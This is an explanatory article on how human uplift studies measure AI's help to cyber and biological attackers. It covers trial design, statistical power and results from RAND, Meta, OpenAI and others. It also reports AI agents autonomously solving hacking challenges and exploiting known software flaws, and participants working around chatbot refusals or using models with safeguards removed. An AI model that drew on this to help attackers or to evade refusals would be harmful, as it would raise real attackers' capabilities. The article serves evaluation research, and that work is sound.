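# How reliably human uplift studies measure AI's help to cyber attackers

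## How an uplift study is designed

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI system changes what people can achieve. Researchers give some participants access to the AI, withhold it from others, set both groups the same task and compare the results. Governments and AI companies use such studies to judge whether a model would help people do dangerous things they could not otherwise do, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The method comes from medicine and economics. The best-known uplift studies of misuse are in biology, so researchers designing a hacking study usually start from those.

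Uplift is the difference that AI access makes to what a person achieves, compared with a similar person without it, and it can be negative. Some organisations use the word differently. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

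### Why chance has to assign the AI

Suppose a participant would score Y₁ with AI and Y₀ without it. The uplift for that person is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both numbers, because a person who has solved a task once no longer comes to it fresh. Researchers compare group averages instead, and the difference they see has two parts:

observed difference = average uplift of the people with AI + the gap in Y₀ between the two groups

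The second part is the head start one group would have even if nobody had AI. When a coin toss decides who gets the AI, the head start is zero on average. Any head start in a particular study is due to luck, and it shrinks as the groups grow. An experiment that assigns the treatment by chance is a randomised controlled trial (RCT). Its control group is the participants who go without the AI under study, though they may still have search engines or other tools.

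NeuroGrid, a hacking contest, is an example of a comparison in which people chose their own group. Hack The Box, a company that runs a hacking-training platform, held it over 72 hours in November 2025. It had 36 capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises in which the player hacks a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved one or more, against 46% of the human-only teams. Averaged over the challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

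Teams chose for themselves whether to compete with AI, though Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* repeats the term. Both sides faced the same challenges over the same three days, but the AI contest had its own prize of $50,000 in AI credits for the top three. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the entrant 0ca (2025) described finishing fifth with an autonomous hacking program already adapted to Hack The Box's contests, six machines running in parallel and models from several companies. Without AI, such an entrant would be unlikely to perform like the average human-only team. 0ca also reported solving no challenge by hand, so the contest partly measured AI working with light supervision rather than uplift.

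The same problem affects the comparison between stronger and weaker teams. The ratio was 3.2 among all teams but 1.69 among the top 5% of each side, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box takes this to mean that AI helps weaker players most, but the same pattern would appear if the human-only contest drew more casual entrants. The teams' skill wasn't measured beforehand, so there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

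### Three trials in biology

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one of the first randomised trials of AI misuse. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading large language model (LLM). In supervised sessions of up to five hours, participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which ones had AI help.

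Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it. OpenAI had tested many outcomes, which makes false positives more likely, so it applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome. The gap between experts and students is also hard to interpret because the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

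RAND's trial tested teams over seven weeks, rather than individuals over hours as OpenAI's had. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports how 12 three-person teams each planned an attack under one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an LLM. Each member could work at most 80 hours. Eight specialists rated each written plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings by geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan rated 9 on one and 1 on the other therefore scores 3, rather than the misleading 5 an ordinary average would give.

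Plans made with an LLM were not significantly more viable. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, give a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if AI access had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 64% of the time. But with only four internet-only teams, the make-up of each team mattered a great deal. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the researchers noticed partway through that some teams were struggling with the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team of experienced LLM users, which scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. This was a single team and was not randomly assigned, so its score is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt the study's finding that AI had no effect.

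Both trials graded written plans, whereas Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested people in a laboratory. Its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading LLMs with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

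That is a difference of one person. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by splitting the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In cell culture, the task where the difference came closest to statistical significance, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range that still included no effect.

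Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew lessons from it in a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. One was that the control group's results are useful on their own. Biologists had disagreed about how far novices get unaided, and the trial provided a baseline for future results. That lesson also applies to hacking studies, as do random assignment, blocked websites and the recording of intermediate steps.

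The laboratory result carries over to hacking much less well. Part of the difficulty in the laboratory was manual, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A hacker works at a keyboard, where an AI agent that runs commands can carry out a step instead of explaining it. Scoring is also easier, since a participant in a CTF either finds the hidden string or doesn't. But unlike a cell culture, a real network may have defenders who notice and respond.

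### Who stands in for the attacker

Published results seldom show the practical trade-offs in an uplift study. To learn about them, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one, in fields including biosecurity and cybersecurity. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and the sample was heavily American. The interviews still covered 16 studies, including three that their researchers did not expect to publish.

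Criminals and foreign intelligence officers don't volunteer for experiments, so studies usually recruit students instead. Students are cheaper and easier to find than professionals, and they are suitable for testing whether AI enables people to carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. Testing whether AI makes capable attackers more dangerous requires professionals, who are expensive and scarce. Righetti adds that success is harder to define for experts, because the interesting expert tasks are ones nobody has done before.

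Company staff and people with security clearances are convenient participants, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI safety tests, that both may know more than the attackers they represent. Studies also need to define "novice". For chemistry, Gupta and colleagues define a novice as someone who has completed at least one college course but not a major or minor. Active Site's novices were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. Readers would misjudge both studies if they took "novice" to mean a random member of the public.

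Attackers' motivation is harder to imitate in a study than their knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues recommend decent hourly pay with bonuses for reaching milestones, since real attackers may be persistent. Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat.

### What the control group may use

Comparing AI users with a control group that has no AI measures the technology's total effect. This comparison is the cleanest in principle, but it gets harder to arrange every year because search engines now show AI-generated answers and much of the web is AI-generated text. Some developers therefore specify "2023 level online resources" for the control group, a phrase McCaslin and colleagues quote from Anthropic. Active Site blocked LLMs on the laptops and the network, and let participants read discussion forums but not post.

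Giving the control group ordinary search, including any built-in AI, is closer to what an unassisted attacker would have today. But because that built-in AI changes, two studies run a year apart no longer have the same baseline.

A third option is to give the control group an older AI model. This suits a company deciding whether to release a new model, since attackers already have the old one and the release would add only the difference between them. But small increases can add up unnoticed, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. If five successive models each raised attackers' success rate by four percentage points over the previous one, each study would show only a small increase, but the total would be 20 points. A comparison with an older model is therefore a poor measure of total danger, and a study with room for three groups does better to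 include one with no AI too.

### One step or the whole chain

An attack chain is the sequence of stages an attacker must complete, from reconnaissance to the final goal. Researchers can test one stage closely or ask participants to complete the whole chain, and the result can depend on which they choose.

Studies of narrow tasks can detect modest effects because the tasks are quick and many people can finish them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based biology problems. In Active Site's study, novices using models of roughly the same generation showed no significant gain in finishing the core laboratory work. The two findings are compatible. If every stage of an attack has to succeed and one stage succeeds 5% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only 5% of the time even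 if AI makes every other stage certain. Studies of narrow tasks miss that bottleneck unless they happen to include that stage.

End-to-end tasks catch it, but when very few people finish, such as nine out of 153, there is little to compare. The usual compromise is to assign the whole chain and score each stage, as Hong and colleagues did. This seems the best default for hacking, provided the stages resemble those of a real attack. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that realism was a major worry, and that if the lab environment does not resemble the real world, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on untested routes.

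Gupta and colleagues distinguish between making a plan and improving one. Their first group planned without AI on day one and revised with it on day two; a second planned only without AI, and a third only with it. Comparing the third group's plans with the other groups' first-day plans gives AI's effect on planning from scratch. Comparing the first group's plans from the two days is meant to give AI's effect on revision. This second comparison is weaker evidence because no group revised without AI, and people often improve a plan when they get another day.

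### Training in AI use

A study with untrained participants measures how much AI helps such people at their current skill level, while one with trained participants comes closer to measuring the most the model can help. Most practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted wanted participants to have training or prior experience when the aim is to find a model's maximum effect. An industry practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner may show little uplift and then succeed at the same task after six months of learning the tools.

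If only the AI group gets the training, however, it may also learn something about the task, which would make the comparison unfair. Active Site avoided this by training all 153 people for four hours before assigning them to groups. Even after this training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask an LLM about. OpenAI found no effect of prior LLM experience on accuracy, but its subgroups were too small for a firm conclusion.

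### Secret AI use and models that change

Access to the treatment is harder to restrict in an uplift study than in a drug trial, because the control group can often use AI at home. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI, and gains as much from it as the AI group does, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − c) times the true one. In Active Site's study, four of the 76 control participants (about 5%) admitted occasional use, so known cheating could have hidden only a small part of any effect. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, though actual use may have been higher. Practitioners suggest supplying locked-down laptops, keeping the groups apart and offering an amnesty afterwards so that participants who broke the rules will admit it.

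The AI can also change during a study. The practitioner with the cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the public models could run code and install tools when the team began its design, but that the same model later refused far more often. Over three months, they said, "you're comparing apples and oranges." If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, they have received different treatments. The developer can prevent this by guaranteeing a frozen version for the length of the study, which outside researchers can request but not enforce.

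Researchers must also decide whether to test the model as sold, with safeguards that make it refuse some requests, or to remove those safeguards and measure the underlying model. In hacking studies, they need to report which version they tested, because a result with safeguards on holds only until users find a way around them.

An uplift study can blind its graders to which participants used an AI, but it can't blind the participants themselves. They know whether they are using one, and may try harder or give up sooner because of it.

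Published guidance now covers most of these decisions. McCaslin and colleagues list what to disclose, including the participants' AI experience, the models they used and whether safeguards were on. Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines, which include fixing the model version and watching for unsanctioned AI use. They also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. By contrast, OpenAI's trial report argues that in safety testing a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. A strict threshold makes sense for a claim that AI helps attackers, but much less sense when a model passes a safety test because the evidence of uplift falls short of that threshold.

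### Help now and help later

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies often conflate how much AI helps people now with how much the same model would help them after they had spent a few years learning to use it. A trial with ordinary participants measures the first, but safety decisions often depend on the second.

Righetti makes a similar point about the Active Site trial, which measured the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Outsiders may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Both points suggest that a short trial understates how much a model will eventually help an attacker, though Righetti cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate that help overall.

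To get closer to the second answer, researchers can recruit people who already use AI well. They can also test the model alone and compare its results with those of assisted novices, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. If the model does better alone, its users are not getting all they could from it. Or researchers can follow people for longer. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) tracked one novice learning an AI hacking tool for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 contestants from the previous year's competition. A study of one volunteer without random assignment cannot estimate uplift, but this one lasted about as long as such skills take to develop.

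New models can come out before a long trial ends. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, which cost $1.9 million. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between, reasoning that a developer who learns of a problem late can still tighten a model's safeguards. This doesn't hold for a model whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

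## The main hacking trials and how to read a null result

Most of the published evidence on how much AI helps people hack comes from two studies, one published by Meta in 2024 and a larger one run by RAND in 2025 and early 2026. Neither found clear evidence that AI helped people complete an attack. A null result like this can mean that AI made little difference, or that the study was too small to detect the difference.

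### Meta's study of its own staff

Meta tested Llama 3 405B, its largest Llama 3 model, on 62 employees who volunteered (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no LLM, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 available as a chatbot. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

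With Llama 3, novices completed 22% more phases and were about nine minutes faster per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and were less than two minutes faster. Neither group's change in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the model.

Comparing people with themselves is a sensible choice for a small study, because it removes the differences in skill that would otherwise separate two groups. But everyone in Meta's study used the AI second, so the result mixes three things:

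measured difference = uplift + effect of going second + difference in difficulty between the challenges

Practice would inflate the apparent uplift, since volunteers could reuse in the second hour what they learned in the first. Other effects would hide uplift. Wan and colleagues mention that some second sessions may have run into scheduled meetings, and that volunteers hesitated to interrupt the model's answers because they wanted the observers to have complete output. Tiredness would also lower the second score. A difference in difficulty could push the result either way. Readers can't work out the net effect from the published results, so the novices' 22% could overstate or understate how much Llama 3 helped them.

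The usual remedy is a crossover design, in which a random half of the participants use AI first and the other half use it second. Practice and tiredness then affect both conditions equally on average. Swapping the challenges between the two groups balances difficulty in the same way.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects, but elsewhere in the paper they call the uplift for both groups "negligible", a stronger claim than the data support.

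### RAND's randomised trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial on less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to attempt three complete attack chains. Those with access to AI used the models as chatbots, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

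RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that the uplift estimates for completing a chain were generally not significant.

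AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills or the motivation to keep going, rather than improving their performance evenly throughout. If that is right, AI's main effect on novices may be to increase the number who make a serious attempt. A trial that pays people to attend would miss part of this effect, because payment gives its control group a reason to keep trying that unpaid novices at home don't have.

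Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, their times would lower the AI group's average speed even though AI had helped them.

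Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured models with at least some of their safeguards on.

### What a trial of this size can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a trial with n people in each group and a success rate of around p, the smallest difference it can detect with that much power is roughly:

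smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the gap between the groups would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the trial to find a significant result four times out of five.

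| People per group | Smallest detectable difference when about half succeed |
|---|---|
| 39 | 32 percentage points |
| 55 | 27 percentage points |
| 78 | 22 percentage points |
| 120 | 18 percentage points |
| 390 | 10 percentage points |

RAND's trial had about 78 people per group, so even with all participants pooled, it could reliably detect only gains of about 22 percentage points or more. Results for a single skill tier are based on fewer people. If, for illustration, the participants were split evenly between two tiers, each tier would have about 39 people per group. If AI truly raised novices' success rate by 18 points, a trial of that size would miss the effect about two times in three. An observed gain of 18 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +40, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

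These figures assume that about half the participants succeed, which is when a difference is hardest to detect. At a success rate near 20%, a trial with groups of 39 could detect a difference of about 25 percentage points.

The evidence that AI helps novices more is weaker still. The two tiers gained 18 and 5 points, but both gains are uncertain, and the 13-point gap between them is more uncertain than either. Detecting a gap that size would take about 460 people in each of the four groups. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call their evidence on this point limited.

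RAND's trial was not unusually small for an uplift study. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per group if split evenly. Gupta and colleagues list a laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. A trial that small could miss almost any effect.

Small trials can still detect very large effects. Gupta and colleagues count 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which found a fourfold gain in accuracy. Measuring accuracy over many questions also provides more information about each person than a single pass or fail. RAND's null result is therefore reasonable evidence against a dramatic effect on the easiest chain, but not against a moderate effect.

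A null result alone doesn't show that a model is safe. To show that, its developer should state beforehand the smallest uplift that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If half of participants succeed with or without AI, a study would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points.

### When nearly everyone fails

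RAND's harder chains had a floor effect. They were so difficult that almost everyone scored at the bottom, which left little room to see a difference between the groups. If AI raised the success rate on such a chain from 1% to 3%, detecting the change would take more than 760 people per group, nearly ten times as many as RAND had. Yet if thousands of people were trying to attack real systems, tripling the number who succeed would matter a great deal.

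A floor result is still useful because it limits how large the effect could have been. If none of 78 people with AI complete a chain, the true success rate for people like them is unlikely to be above about 4%. That would be good evidence that chatbots of the time had not made the attack easy for novices. But the limit applies only to the tools people used, and Sperisen and colleagues found that AI agents could solve the same challenges within months of the trial.

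Tasks can also be too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a task that very few people in the control group can finish, since AI cannot raise a success rate that is already near 100%. A hard task helps only if the AI group has a realistic chance of finishing it. Researchers planning a hacking trial could find the right difficulty by running a small pilot with and without AI before recruiting the full sample.

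They also suggest splitting the task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would be particularly useful for attack chains, where few novices would otherwise reach the later stages, and those who did would be the most capable. Letting everyone attempt every stage would show whether AI helps with the later ones too. It wouldn't replace a full attempt at the chain, because real attackers can't skip a stage they fail.

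### Describing behaviour or testing hypotheses

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory go further and argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. They asked ten laboratory employees with no experience of biology experiments to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT completed all the steps on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

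They argue that a formal test of whether uplift occurs doesn't make sense, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They also think that regulators and developers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They recommend that researchers instead record the mistakes people make at each step and how they use the AI. While preparing the study, for example, the team noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one, which a comparison of success rates would not have revealed.

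Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went back to the transcripts from Active Site's laboratory trial, which had found no significant uplift, and found that the LLMs had often given incorrect advice. Many people had attributed the null result to a lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily supply. But a better model can correct bad advice, so knowing the cause of a null result helps researchers judge how long it will hold.

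*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants at a live university hacking contest, logged everything they asked an AI assistant, and surveyed them before and afterwards. This is a good way to learn how people use AI when hacking, but without a randomised group working unaided, it can't show how many more challenges they solved because of the AI.

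The variation between people that Romero-Severson and colleagues describe is a reason to recruit more participants. Some decisions also require a yes or no, such as whether a company releases a model. Paskov and colleagues note that leading developers have committed to risk thresholds based on evaluations.

These decisions are another reason to preregister trials, which means publishing the main outcome and the planned analysis before collecting data. A hacking study can measure completion, speed and progress through each stage, for novices and experts separately, so a company could emphasise whichever result made its model look safest. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that researchers also register what they expect different results to imply about the real world, so that nobody can reinterpret an unwelcome finding later.

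The Los Alamos team is closer to this position than you would expect from its argument against statistical power. It recommends running one or more large trials, possibly through a consortium, and using them to build cheaper tests for later models. It also suggests that if a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should, as a rule of thumb, have at least 100 people to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one such success, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

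A large preregistered trial that records every AI conversation would serve both purposes. The main argument for a small descriptive study is that it costs less, but such a study works best as preparation for a larger trial rather than a replacement.

### Whether novice results apply to experts

In both hacking studies, novices appeared to gain more from AI than experienced participants did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) notes that research on AI at work tends to find the same pattern. This is plausible because an expert already knows much of what a chatbot can explain.

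However, the pattern depends partly on the task's difficulty. Most experts solve an easy challenge unaided, so they have little room to improve. On a hard challenge, novices may fail even with AI, while experts are close enough to success for a little help to matter. RAND's 18-point gain came from its easiest chain, where a novice advantage would be most likely to appear.

Which group appears to benefit more from AI also depends on the measure. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 28% and experts' from 90% to 95%. Novices gain far more in percentage points, but the experts' failure rate halves. In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, the gap in solve rates was widest among weaker teams, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones.

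There is little direct evidence on how much AI helps skilled attackers. RAND deliberately studied less skilled people, and the experts in Meta's study had one hour each with a 2024 chatbot. Trials of professional software developers are the closest substitute, because they test people with years of experience on difficult technical work.

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so every developer worked under both conditions. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

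That misjudgement is probably METR's most useful finding for research on hacking, because it is a good reason not to treat people's impressions of a tool as measurements. Some of the novices in Meta's study said they felt they learned faster with Llama 3, and experienced hackers often have strong opinions about which tools help them.

The slowdown itself is much less likely to carry over to attackers. The developers in METR's study knew their code extremely well and had to meet high quality standards. An attacker usually faces an unfamiliar system and needs only something that works, though mistakes can alert defenders. METR also measured how long people took on work they could already do. A skilled attacker might gain much more from AI on an attack they couldn't otherwise carry out, and a trial of routine tasks wouldn't measure that gain.

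In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) worried that readers might wrongly conclude from the slowdown that AI tools were not useful in general. A second experiment, which began in August 2025, suggested a speedup instead. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% among ten developers from the first trial and by 4% among 47 new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero.

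METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

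An average can also hide large differences. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated speedups from about 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. Its author leaned towards high values in places to explore what METR might have missed, so the upper figures are not best guesses.

A trial of professional hackers would probably face the same recruitment problem. The people who rely most on AI would be the least willing to spend a day without it, and their absence would make AI look less useful than it is. One solution is to give every participant AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training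 script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

Researchers could adapt this design to expert hacking by giving everyone the same target and measuring how long each group takes to reach a given stage. To estimate total uplift from AI, they would still need some experts willing to work without it. Offering higher pay for a shorter session may be the most practical way to recruit them.

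## What tests of AI attacking on its own say about uplift

RAND's null result came from people using chatbots. In June 2026, some of the same researchers (Sperisen and colleagues) published a retest in which Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, attempted the trial's challenges. It solved each one in under an hour, and model usage for the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to get past processes that had hung. Participants in the human trial had eight hours, and almost none of them finished the harder challenges.

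### What the retest changes

The trial's result still stands for 2025 chatbots, but within months it was no longer a good guide to current risk. The retest can't fully explain why, because it both used newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and let them act as agents. If the switch from chatbot to agent explains most of the change in results, models already on sale during the trial might have solved the challenges as agents, and the trial understated the danger even at the time. Opus 4.1, which RAND's participants had used as a chatbot, scored well enough as an agent in a university hacking contest to have placed fifth among the human teams. This evidence is only suggestive, because the contest had different challenges.

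Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve RAND's challenges. That is probably close to the truth, but they tested the agent rather than novices using it, and a novice might not recognise that a process had hung. A trial to check this would need few people because the expected effect is so large. With a dozen per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 0% to 50%.

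In at least one run, the researchers also saw an AI model use progress that a different model had left on the target. They present this as a warning about systems that haven't been fully cleaned up after an attack. This head start also means that the second model's time and cost were lower than they would have been on a fresh target.

### From an agent's success to a person's uplift

An agent that completes an attack alone shows what someone able to run it could achieve. Uplift also depends on what that person could have done otherwise. In the simplest case, people hand the whole task to the agent if they can get it running, and work unaided if they can't. Then:

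uplift = r × (s − Y₀)

Here r is the chance that the person gets the agent running, s is the agent's success rate on its own, and Y₀ is the person's success rate without AI.

Suppose r is 80% and s is 95%. A novice who succeeds 2% of the time unaided then gains about 74 percentage points, while an expert who succeeds 90% of the time unaided gains 4 points, even though the agent's score is the same in both cases. If defenders cut the agent's success rate, s, to 10%, the novice's gain falls to about 6 points.

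Most tests of autonomous AI measure only the AI's own success rate (s). RAND's two studies also provide the success rate of people without AI (Y₀) on the same challenges. People without AI almost never finished the harder challenges, and the agent finished all of them, so uplift on those challenges is close to 100 percentage points for a novice who can run the agent.

The formula leaves out speed and scale, which matter most for experts. An expert who gains little on a single attack might use agents to run fifty at once. The formula also assumes that the agent works alone, but people often step in.

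### When the person is the bottleneck

The university contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* had 17 new challenges and lasted 24 hours. The researchers gave participants a chat assistant with a choice of three Claude models, then ran the same models as autonomous agents on the same challenges. The strongest agent solved 12 of the 17, which would have put it second among the human teams. It took about four hours and $95 of model usage.

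The chat logs help explain why people did worse with the same models. Most had expected to work by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested, and typically sent back the output 23 seconds later. Much of the time, they were only copying text between the assistant and the computer, which an agent does itself.

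People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their attempts, compared with 27% for those with less. The researchers suggest that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. However, they measured AI skill by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, which partly reflects hacking experience.

The agent's second place also overstates how well the agents generally did, because it belongs to the best of 12 combinations of model and agent software. With the same model, Sonnet 4.5, the four agents solved between 3 and 12 challenges. But an attacker wouldn't have needed much luck to choose a good one, because Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product, solved 11.

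Human help could still improve on the best agent. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and guided it through two, which raised its score enough for first place. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program that needed a screen, and a person with relevant experience pointed it towards a different approach. The developers knew which challenges the agent had failed, so this wasn't equivalent to winning the contest. But it suggests that an agent's solo score is a reasonable estimate of what novices could achieve if they left it alone, and may be too low for experts who can recognise when its approach won't work.

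### Exploiting known flaws

An earlier dispute was about what attackers could do without the AI. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-4 against 15 publicly known flaws that some users might not have patched. The agent exploited 13 when the researchers gave it each flaw's official description, and only one when they didn't. The other models they tested exploited none.

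Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, replied that attack code for most of these flaws was already public and that the agent could search the web. It might have found and adapted existing code rather than working out the attack itself. The fall from 13 to one doesn't show which it did, because removing the description took away both the technical explanation and the details the agent would have needed for a search.

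Rohlf's objection is partly about Y₀. If a single search turns up working attack code, a moderately skilled person could use it without GPT-4, and the agent would mainly save time. A novice who can't get the public code to work might still gain a lot from the agent. Fang and colleagues' study had no human comparison group, so it can't show how much either person would gain.

The objection is weaker for the agents of 2026. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on code written by more skilled programmers, but Claude Code can write and run code on demand.

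### Finding new flaws

Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, looks for unreported software flaws. Its first publicised find, in 2024, was in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's researchers had narrowed the search by selecting recent code changes and asking the agent to look for related problems. The SQLite developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. When Google announced 20 more finds in August 2025, it said the agent had found and reproduced each one without human intervention, and that an expert had checked the reports before they went out.

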